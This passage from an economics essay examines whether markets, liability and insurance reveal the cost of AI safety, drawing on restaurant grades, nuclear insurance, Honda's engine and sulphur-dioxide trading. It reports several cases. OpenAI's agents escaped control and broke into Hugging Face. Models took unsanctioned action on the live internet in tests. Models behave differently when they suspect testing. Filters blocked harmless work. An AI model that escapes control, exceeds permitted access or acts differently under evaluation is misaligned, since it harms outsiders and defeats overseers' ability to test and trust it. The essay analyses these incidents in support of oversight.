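Without the hospital result, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but generous inspectors could explain some of the increase. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. The original study is therefore better evidence that customers respond to a clear grade than that grades make food safer.

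How the grade is presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the site cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a special alert cut them by a further 9%. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain or having many regular customers gave restaurants some reason to stay clean, but that grade cards still brought a significant improvement.

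AI models have no equivalent of the card in the window, with one inspector and one scale for every seller.

### Business customers who pay for accidents

Businesses that build products on a rented AI model have a selfish reason to want it safe, because its failures hurt them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that rent AI from one provider. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The provider first does some safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then add its own safety training before competing for customers.

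The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the others, and it ignores their loss when it decides how much to spend. If there are *m* agencies and they do at least some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas give

training they choose ÷ training best for joint profit = [(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − *γ*)]^(1 ÷ (1 + *β*))

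where *γ* measures how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. Training here includes the useful part of what the provider has already done.

If *γ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. Two agencies then train their chatbots 15% more than would maximize their joint profit, and five agencies train theirs 53% more. However, each chatbot gets about 17% less training with five agencies than with two, because each agency has fewer sales to justify the expense. More competition can therefore increase the excess over the most profitable level while making every chatbot less safe. The training is excessive only from the industry's point of view, because even five agencies train their chatbots about 3% too little once the benefit to customers from cheaper and more plentiful services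 is counted too.

The provider may do too little training, because its training benefits every agency but it collects only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose that it charges a fixed subscription and keeps half of the gain, and that it must do four times as much training to be twice as useful to the agencies. It then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies still train their own chatbots, they make up the difference. Customers get equally safe chatbots, but each agency pays to repeat work that the provider could have done once. Adding up the agencies' bills would therefore overestimate what that level of safety needs to cost.

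Tsoy expects these results to hold with several providers, since competition between them would mainly lower their fees. But Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors, which become rarer at a predictable rate as the training data grows. It also assumes that the travel agency pays for those errors. The agency has no comparable reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the same AI model to design a weapon.

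### What customers say they would pay

Some of the most detailed figures on what people would pay for a more trustworthy AI concern privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions to an AI assistant, with the option of taking neither. The researchers varied the price and three features at random to estimate how much each feature was worth. People would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the training data. No one actually paid, so the true figures may be lower.

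All three features benefit the person paying. The most valuable one, preventing all human review, could work against safety, because developers sometimes need people to read suspicious conversations to catch misuse. A customer who would pay $11.20 a month for that feature would see such monitoring as a defect.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that could help with everyday tasks. People who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something, but trust was not significantly associated with the amount. If safety measures attract customers by increasing their trust in AI, a careful developer may find it easier to gain customers than to charge each of them more. An outsider who estimated the value of safety from the developer's prices would then miss most of it.

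Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is more optimistic. WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025) quotes her as saying, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She compares Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. She thinks a business that knows one model invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content has no reason to choose a worse one, so the market partly regulates itself.

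The comparison with car safety works best for dangers to the buyer. Crash tests reassure the people who will sit in the car, and a model that invents fewer facts is a better product. Measures that protect other people are more like a bonnet designed to spare pedestrians, which the driver may never think about. Customers who would never ask for a less safe model still ask for fewer interruptions, as Anthropic found when its filters for Fable 5 blocked harmless work.

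Kahn argues in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that a reputation for safety may still help win business customers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it reassures corporate buyers. But Fortune (2026) suggests that his constant warnings about AI may be part of the company's problem. Customers who hear that AI is dangerous may buy less of it from every seller, including the most careful one.

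### The dispute with the Pentagon

Customers had an unusually clear chance to reward a safety policy in early 2026. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI made a deal that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), would effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified work.

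Customers responded immediately, according to figures from the app analytics company Sensor Tower reported in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day, more than doubling in two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60% over the same two days. About four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT on February 28 as on the day before. On March 2 Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

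The damage to ChatGPT was smaller than these figures suggest. Its daily American users fell by only about 2% from the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been gaining popularity before the dispute. Lee puts it 124th in the American App Store on January 28, and KQ2 reports that it was around 42nd in early February, when Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement. The dispute probably caused most of that weekend's jump, but not the whole rise.

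The episode shows that some customers will switch products over a developer's principles, at least when those principles are explained in the news and don't make the product worse for them. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance did not make it slower or more expensive for ordinary users. A misuse filter gets far less publicity and sometimes interrupts customers' own work, so a developer could not count on one to attract customers in the same way.

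Fortune (2026) reports that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week, but that Anthropic also lost large partnerships with defence contractors. Many of the new users may have paid nothing, and a single contractor can be worth thousands of subscriptions. Without figures for the lost contracts, we can't tell whether *M*, the profit lost on customers who moved to rivals, is positive or negative.

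## Harm to outsiders and rare disasters

Customers will sometimes pay for safety that protects them, but most of the damage from a serious AI accident would fall on other people. An AI model's price can therefore suit the developer and its customers and still be wrong for society, because it leaves out what everyone else stands to lose.

### A worthwhile measure that no developer adopts

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society's expected loss falls from $100 million a year to $50 million, a gain of $50 million a year from a measure that costs $20 million.

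If the developer would have to pay for at most $10 billion of the damage, the measure lowers its own expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million. It would be spending $20 million to save $5 million, so it declines. It might also lose customers to less careful rivals, which is another reason to decline that the example leaves out.

Knowing the exact cost would not change this decision, but competition can still help by making the measure cheaper. If one developer found a way to do the same job for $4 million, the others would have reason to copy it, because each has $5 million a year at stake. But they would have no such reason until the cost fell below a tenth of what the measure is worth to society.

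### Liability and firms that cannot pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make the price of a model reflect the harm it may cause. If the developer had to pay for the whole $100 billion, the measure would save it $50 million a year, and the developer would adopt it without a regulator's order. The remaining expected loss of $50 million would become a cost of doing business, and customers would pay part of it in the price of the model.

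Liability works only if the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care. The measure in the example only halves the developer's expected bill under strict liability, where a firm pays whenever it causes harm, but it removes the bill entirely under a negligence rule if courts accept the measure as proper care.

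| Most the developer can pay | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $25 billion | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

Under strict liability, the $20 million measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $40 billion to lose, but under negligence $20 billion would be enough. Even a developer worth that much might not be able to pay after an accident, since its shares would probably fall as soon as the news broke.

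Under a negligence rule, courts can also use what competition reveals about the cost of safety measures. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless in leaving out a filter would want to know that a rival had run one for $20 million a year. But a careful developer does not have to pay for harm its product still causes, so it may launch a product whose remaining risk to outsiders is greater than its benefits.

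Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies, direct safety rules and criminal penalties, and each has a weakness. A minimum level of assets, for example, would shut out a small firm that could easily afford the expected damage of $100,000 but not the worst case of several million.

### The law in late 2026

It is still unclear who would have to pay for most of the harm that AI could do to outsiders. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, but victims won few cases under the old rules. In Britain, someone injured by an AI system must usually prove negligence, and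 courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for AI developers.

Contracts allocate some of the losses between developers and their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Large developers promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but Allen notes that those promises don't cover deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks.

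An outsider has no contract with the AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help defend others. OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint also argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to "bear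 the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

The fines OpenAI faces in California could be trivial. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. It might count many more violations, such as one for every customer who read a misleading promise. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, either of which could cost far more than the fines.

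According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If so, a court order would impose costs on OpenAI alone, and its losses from complying would overstate the cost of a rule that applied to every developer.

### What an insurance premium could reveal

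An insurer that covered the developer in the example for $10 billion would pay out an average of $10 million a year without the safety measure and $5 million with it. It could therefore offer a discount of up to $5 million a year for the measure. Competing insurers would tend to pass on most of that saving, and anyone who saw the two premiums could estimate how much risk the measure removes.

Voluntary insurance would not persuade this developer to adopt the measure, because the discount is no larger than what the developer already stood to save. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, the discount would be $50 million, and the developer would spend the $20 million. The developer would not choose to buy that much cover. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 that insures itself for $100,000 spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have had to pay.

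To calculate the discount, the insurer has to estimate the frequency and size of accidents with and without the measure. It also has to check that the developer keeps using the measure, since an insured firm has less to fear from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when they can't. An insurer could inspect the records of a misuse filter fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding out whether engineers take warnings seriously.

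*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use against moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer's work, require particular precautions or refuse to pay after gross negligence. These tools have worked in some industries. Allen notes that American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who replaced their roofs when premiums rose.

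Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. Allen cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

Competition between insurers may work even less well for rare disasters. The insurer with the most optimistic estimate of the risk can offer the lowest premium and win the most customers, and it may look well run for decades before a disaster happens. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the leading AI developers own jointly, with a law requiring them to buy cover for catastrophes. Without competitors, this insurer could be stricter, but nobody could check its premiums against another insurer's. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence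 Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not finance the research.

### Many losses from one cause

AI is hard to insure partly because so many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. Its average payout is $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will receive 20 claims or fewer in almost every year, so $20 million is nearly always enough.

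If all 1,000 firms use the same model and the losses come from one flaw in it, the average payout is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it must always have about $1 billion available. If investors want an extra return of 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to charge $50 million on top of the expected $10 million. The premium would then be a poor measure of the risk, because most of it would go towards the investors' return.

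Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, says that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds would bring in more investors, who would still want to be paid for taking on the same risk.

### Which AI risks insurers cover

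Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, but mostly in small amounts. Armilla AI pays up to $25 million when a customer's AI system performs badly or invents facts. AIUC offers up to $50 million. The German insurer Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Such cover could show what reliability costs, because the policy defines failure precisely and the insurer can observe it often.

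AI developers have far less cover than they might need. Allen cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At that level of cover, the $20 million measure would justify a discount of only $150,000 a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

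Many general insurers, by contrast, are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use in their policies, has offered clauses since January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", quotes a definition broad enough to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. By July, Verisk was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

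According to Allen, more than 60 insurers applied to American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI, and regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Those seeking exclusions include Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. W.R. Berkley's proposed clause applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could cancel the cover. AIG obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no plans to use it.

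An exclusion reveals very little about risk, because careful and careless developers alike lose their cover. It shows that the insurer did not want to sell cover at a price it thought customers would pay. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes a prediction that some insurers will charge an additional premium for AI instead of excluding it, which would be much more informative.

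The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about common losses that insurers can count, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. But insurers have no record of $100 billion AI accidents to work from, and none could pay for one alone.

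### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover a large reactor accident at any price that electricity companies could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the companies bought the $60 million of insurance then available and the government promised up to $500 million more.

Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's part. They now carry about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that the owners' liability ends, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

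This arrangement guarantees victims far more money than a single bankrupt company could pay, but it does little to reward care. The owner of the reactor that had the accident would owe the shared fund no more than the owner of any other reactor. A measure that cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would save that owner an average of $80,000 a year in payments to the fund. Owners have stronger reasons to be careful, such as government inspections and the risk of losing the reactor. Premiums also don't reflect the value of preventing damage above $16 billion, because nobody has to insure it.

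Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on nuclear insurance. Allen thinks the comparison is poor. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator. Businesses have built AI into millions of processes, and one flaw could cause losses in thousands of them at once. The comparison works better for accidents at AI developers, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, because only a few companies train models that capable and a regulator could find all of them.

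### How long a clean record has to be

Even a perfectly run insurer would struggle to learn how likely a disaster is if it has never happened. Let *r* be the yearly chance of an accident for one AI system, and *n* the number of system-years observed, where a system-year is one system in operation for one year. If accidents are independent, then

chance of no accident in *n* system-years = (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small.

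That chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: after *n* system-years without an accident, they can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accident-free system-years, and showing that it is below 1 in 2,000, as promised for the $20 million measure, takes about 6,000.

Five developers running one system each would need 600 years to collect the first 3,000 system-years. After ten years without an accident, they could conclude from the rule only that the yearly rate was below 6%. They would also have learned almost nothing about the measure's effect, because the chance of ten years without an accident is about 95% if none of them has adopted it and 97.5% if all of them have.

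Counting every user's copy of a model as a separate system would produce thousands of system-years in a day, but the copies share the same flaws, so they don't provide independent evidence. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a clean record with last year's model may not apply to a much more capable one.

### Near misses and tests

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. American pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. AI developers have near misses too, such as OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. Allen notes another example from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned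 action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

Near misses are most useful for comparing safety measures. If a developer had 80 in one year and 40 in the next, after installing better sandboxes, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. To estimate the risk of a disaster, though, an insurer must also know what share of near misses turn into one:

disasters per year = near misses per year × share that become disasters.

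The rule of three also applies to that share. Eighty near misses without a disaster show only that fewer than about 1 in 27 become disasters. A measure may also prevent many small incidents but not the worst ones. For example, a sandbox that stops careless agents may not stop a very capable one trying to escape.

The number of reported near misses depends on how willing companies are to report them. Xinhua reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its incidents. A company that expects prosecutors to use its reports against it has good reason to write fewer, so stricter liability may leave insurers with less evidence. AIUC, Aon and several other insurers, together with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, have proposed an anonymous database modeled on those used in aviation. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to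 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Tests can provide evidence even faster, since a developer can run 3,000 in a day. If the model behaves well in all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate per run. A model that did a million similar tasks a year could still fail up to 1,000 times, and the tests would not show how much harm each failure would do.

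The result also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish between the two, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose that a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs. This may not affect its behaviour, but an insurer can't assume so. If only the other 10% of runs showed how the model behaves in ordinary use, 3,000 clean runs would contain 300 useful ones. The rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Tests of a separate misuse filter probably suffer less from this problem, because the filter's decision depends on the text it receives and not on a guess about whether it is being tested.

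## Industries in which rivalry or trading showed what protection cost

The cost of a precaution is easier to learn than the chance of a disaster, because a firm can adopt the precaution and add up what it spent without waiting for a disaster to happen. The history of carmakers, power companies and employers shows how much outsiders' ability to learn that cost depends on the rules these firms work under.

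### Honda's engine and the 1975 exhaust limits

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) in their exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the limits for one year if, among other conditions, effective technology was not available in time. Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester applied for the extra year, and in May 1972 the EPA turned them all down.

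Most carmakers were counting on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that burns off pollutants after they leave the engine. Honda, a motorcycle maker with a small share of the car market, changed the engine instead. Its CVCC engine had a small extra chamber around each spark plug. The carburettor fed this chamber a rich mixture of fuel and air, which lit easily, and fed the main cylinder a much thinner one. The burning rich mixture lit the thin mixture, which burned slowly and at a lower peak temperature. The slow burn used up more of the fuel, and the lower temperature limited how much nitrogen oxide formed.

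Honda sent three prototype cars to the EPA in October 1972, and Austin (1972), in *An evaluation of three Honda compound vortex controlled combustion (CVCC) powered vehicles*, wrote up the tests for the agency. Abernathy and Ronan (1980), in *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, give the results as magazines reported them:

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
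|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 federal limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Honda, low mileage | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| Honda, high mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |
| Average conventional engine | 3.9 | 21.0 | 3.2 |

According to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*, Honda's engine was the first to meet all the 1975 emission limits, which Detroit had "tirelessly argued could not be met in time". Honda told the EPA that it no longer wanted a postponement.

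Ford replied in a letter to the National Academy of Sciences that the results covered only light cars and that the design would not suit big V-8 engines. Engineers at Ford and General Motors also said that the engine used 25% more fuel and lost 25% of its power. Honda then fitted its cylinder heads to two General Motors cars, a four-cylinder Vega and a V-8 Impala. Both met the 1975 limits, and the Vega's fuel economy rose slightly, from 17.2 to 17.9 miles per gallon. Ford had better grounds for saying that the engine would probably miss the nitrogen oxide limit planned for 1976. That limit was 0.4 grams per mile, and Honda's cars emitted about twice that at their best.

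The National Academy estimated that a V-8 of Honda's type would cost only $60 more to build than an ordinary one. But Ford estimated that converting its existing factories would cost $150 million for one engine line and $160 million for another, and Detroit's carmakers had already invested heavily in catalytic converters. Honda's result was therefore a better guide to the cost of building a clean engine than to the cost of switching the whole industry to it.

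The regulator similarly distinguished between whether a car could meet the limits, which Honda had shown, and whether the whole industry could meet them on time. In February 1973 a federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider, because wrongly refusing a postponement could do more harm than wrongly granting one. On April 11 the agency's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, postponed the limits for a year. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a record of the hearings that followed, gives his reasons. He found that engines like Honda's could meet the 1975 limits, but that manufacturers could fit them in time to no more than a fraction of the roughly ten million cars Americans would buy that year.

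Ruckelshaus also considered what each witness stood to gain. The carmakers predicted trouble if they had to put catalytic converters on every car at once. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if only they had given it, because they had an interest in "painting a dark picture". But he gave weight to similar warnings from two suppliers of converter parts, because a delay would cost them sales. A regulator could apply the same test to AI safety measures. A warning that misuse filters are not ready would be more convincing from a company that sells them than from a developer that would have to buy them.

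Ruckelshaus set looser interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California, where he expected every new passenger car to need a converter. California accounted for about a tenth of American car sales, so the companies could learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them nationwide. Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981.

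Honda's American car sales rose from about 43,000 in 1974 to 102,000 in 1975, the year it introduced the engine there. Petrol prices had jumped, which helped any small, economical car, so the sales figures can't show what buyers would have paid for cleaner exhaust. Honda's rivals provided better evidence that the engine was practical. Ford, Chrysler, Toyota and Isuzu bought licences to the technology, and General Motors expressed interest in ordering 400,000 engines, more than Honda could supply.

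Honda set up its engine project in 1969, before Congress passed the 1970 limits, but California was already regulating exhaust. As a latecomer, Honda also needed something new to compete with Toyota and Nissan, much like the outsider Hayek expected to find cheaper methods. The federal law made the result visible because it set one numerical target for every carmaker and the EPA ran the tests. Rivals could dispute what Honda's engine would cost them, but not whether it had passed.

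### When carmakers agreed not to compete

Ten years earlier, American carmakers had worked together on pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of holding back such controls since 1953. Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* points out that the federal government had encouraged the companies to cooperate on the problem.

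According to a confidential Justice Department memorandum on the evidence, reprinted in the U.S. Senate record, the carmakers shared their patents and agreed to publicise advances only jointly and to install new devices on the same date. In March 1964 their trade association announced that they aimed to fit exhaust controls to cars sold in California from the 1967 model year. Ford was privately preparing to do so for the 1966 model year, and an internal document recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture". Chrysler had already begun selling cars with its own system to Los Angeles County.

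California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two workable devices. In June 1964 it approved four, all from outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip their 1966 cars, a year earlier than the date they had jointly given in March as the earliest practical one. They revealed this because the law let outside firms set the deadline by proving that their own devices worked.

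The companies settled the federal case in October 1969 without a trial and without admitting anything, so no court tested the memorandum's account. The settlement, a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to delay installation or limit publicity, and from telling regulators jointly whether they could meet a standard unless the agency had authorised a joint statement. When the carmakers later sought to postpone the 1975 limits, each therefore had to make its own case. Ruckelshaus noticed that Ford and General Motors were much less pessimistic about catalytic converters than Chrysler. A joint statement would probably have hidden that difference. One agreed estimate from AI developers of what a safety measure costs could hide similar differences from a regulator.

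European carmakers later colluded over a different technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by reporting the others. All three sold diesel cars that remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. With a larger tank, a car can use more of the solution between refills and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission found, and the companies admitted, that between 2009 and 2014 they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.

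Europe already had binding exhaust limits, but these companies had agreed not to do better than the limits required. A binding rule is therefore not enough to reveal what doing better would cost, because at least one company has to try it.

### The price of a ton of sulphur dioxide

A market in pollution permits can show what it costs to cut pollution without anyone having to report that cost. In 1990 Congress set out to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants to half their 1980 level. It limited total emissions and gave plants permits, each allowing one ton, which they could trade or save for later years. The limits applied to the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to nearly all the rest from 2000. A plant could cut its emissions by burning coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the smoke.

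Suppose that two plants must cut 100 tons between them. The next ton costs plant A $2 for every ton it has already cut, and costs plant B $6 for every ton it has already cut. If each has to cut 50 tons, A's last ton costs $100 and B's costs $300. B would gladly pay A $200 to cut one more ton in its place, and both would gain. They keep trading until the last ton costs the same at both plants:

| | A cuts | B cuts | Cost of A's last ton | Cost of B's last ton | Total cost |
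|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 50 tons | 50 tons | $100 | $300 | $10,000 |
| With trading | 75 tons | 25 tons | $150 | $150 | $7,500 |

The permit price settles at $150. At any higher price, A would cut more and sell its spare permits, and at any lower price, B would cut less and buy permits. An outsider can therefore read the marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting the last ton, from the price without seeing either plant's accounts.

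The price does not show the average cost, which in this example is only $75 a ton. Multiplying the price by the 100 tons would give $15,000, twice what the two plants spent.

The real programme was cheaper than most forecasts, but people made a similar mistake in the opposite direction and exaggerated the saving. By the late 1990s permits cost about $100, and many commentators said that cutting sulphur dioxide had cost a tenth or less of the $1,000 to $2,000 a ton originally expected. *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (Smith, Platt and Ellerman, 1998) objected that this comparison mixed up average cost, marginal cost and the permit price. The early forecasts for the full programme were between $225 and $500 a ton. Plants had spent about $200 a ton on average so far, and the latest estimates for the later years were $185 to $220.

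A permit can sell for less than the average cost of cutting a ton of emissions when there are too many permits. Suppose a scrubber costs $150 per ton to build and $50 per ton to run. Once the owner has built it, the $150 is already spent, and running it makes sense as long as a permit sells for more than $50. If many owners have built scrubbers early, the price can stay at $60 for years even though each ton removed cost $200.

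Part of the fall in cost would have happened without permit trading. Deregulated railways had begun to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest more cheaply, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. The permit price measured the cost of cutting the last ton of emissions at the time, whatever had caused that cost to change. The price also depended on the rules. When the EPA announced plans for stricter limits in 2003, it rose sharply because saved permits would soon be more valuable. By 2012 newer regulations had left the permits with almost no use, and they sold for less than a dollar even though cutting emissions still cost money.

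Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, checked how well the market worked in 2002. They modelled the choice of coal and scrubbers at 761 generating units and inferred from those choices that managers valued a ton of emissions at about $164. Permits cost between $150 and $200, so on average managers acted on the price.

Some power companies ignored the permit price. Since 1995, fourteen of the units had installed scrubbers that cost between $247 and $1,702 per ton removed, when a permit cost about $160. Chan and colleagues estimate that these scrubbers added $88 million to costs in 2002. Many American electricity companies could pass their costs on to customers, and state regulators often let them earn a return on a scrubber as on any other investment. A permit price is a good measure of marginal cost only where firms have reason to choose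 the cheapest method.

Even so, trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a rule that set the same emissions rate cap for every unit and produced the same total emissions. The saving was roughly 20% of what the 761 units spent. Two earlier studies had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion once the programme was fully running. One reason for the gap is that plants were still using up saved permits in 2002, so the limit was looser than the forecasters had assumed and there was less to gain from trading.

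Trading also moved pollution east, because plants west of the Mississippi, close to the low-sulphur coal, sold permits to plants in the more crowded east. Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions with a case in which every plant used only its own permits, including those it had saved. Total emissions were the same in both cases, but trading did $2.1 billion more damage to health, including 386 more deaths. The permit price did not reflect this damage, because a permit cost the same wherever its buyer was, even though a ton emitted near Pittsburgh harmed far more people than a ton in Wyoming.

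The $200 million saving and the $2.1 billion in health damage aren't directly comparable. The saving covers 761 units and compares trading with a uniform rule, while the health damage covers every plant in the programme and compares trading with no trading. For the 761 units alone, health damage was $170 million lower with trading than under the uniform rule.

*The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015), the working paper that preceded the article, gives slightly different figures. It puts the extra health damage at $2.4 billion in 2000 dollars. The article uses 1995 dollars, and inflation accounts for almost all of the difference. The working paper's estimate of the savings, $240 million, was already in 1995 dollars, so the article's lower figure is a revised estimate.

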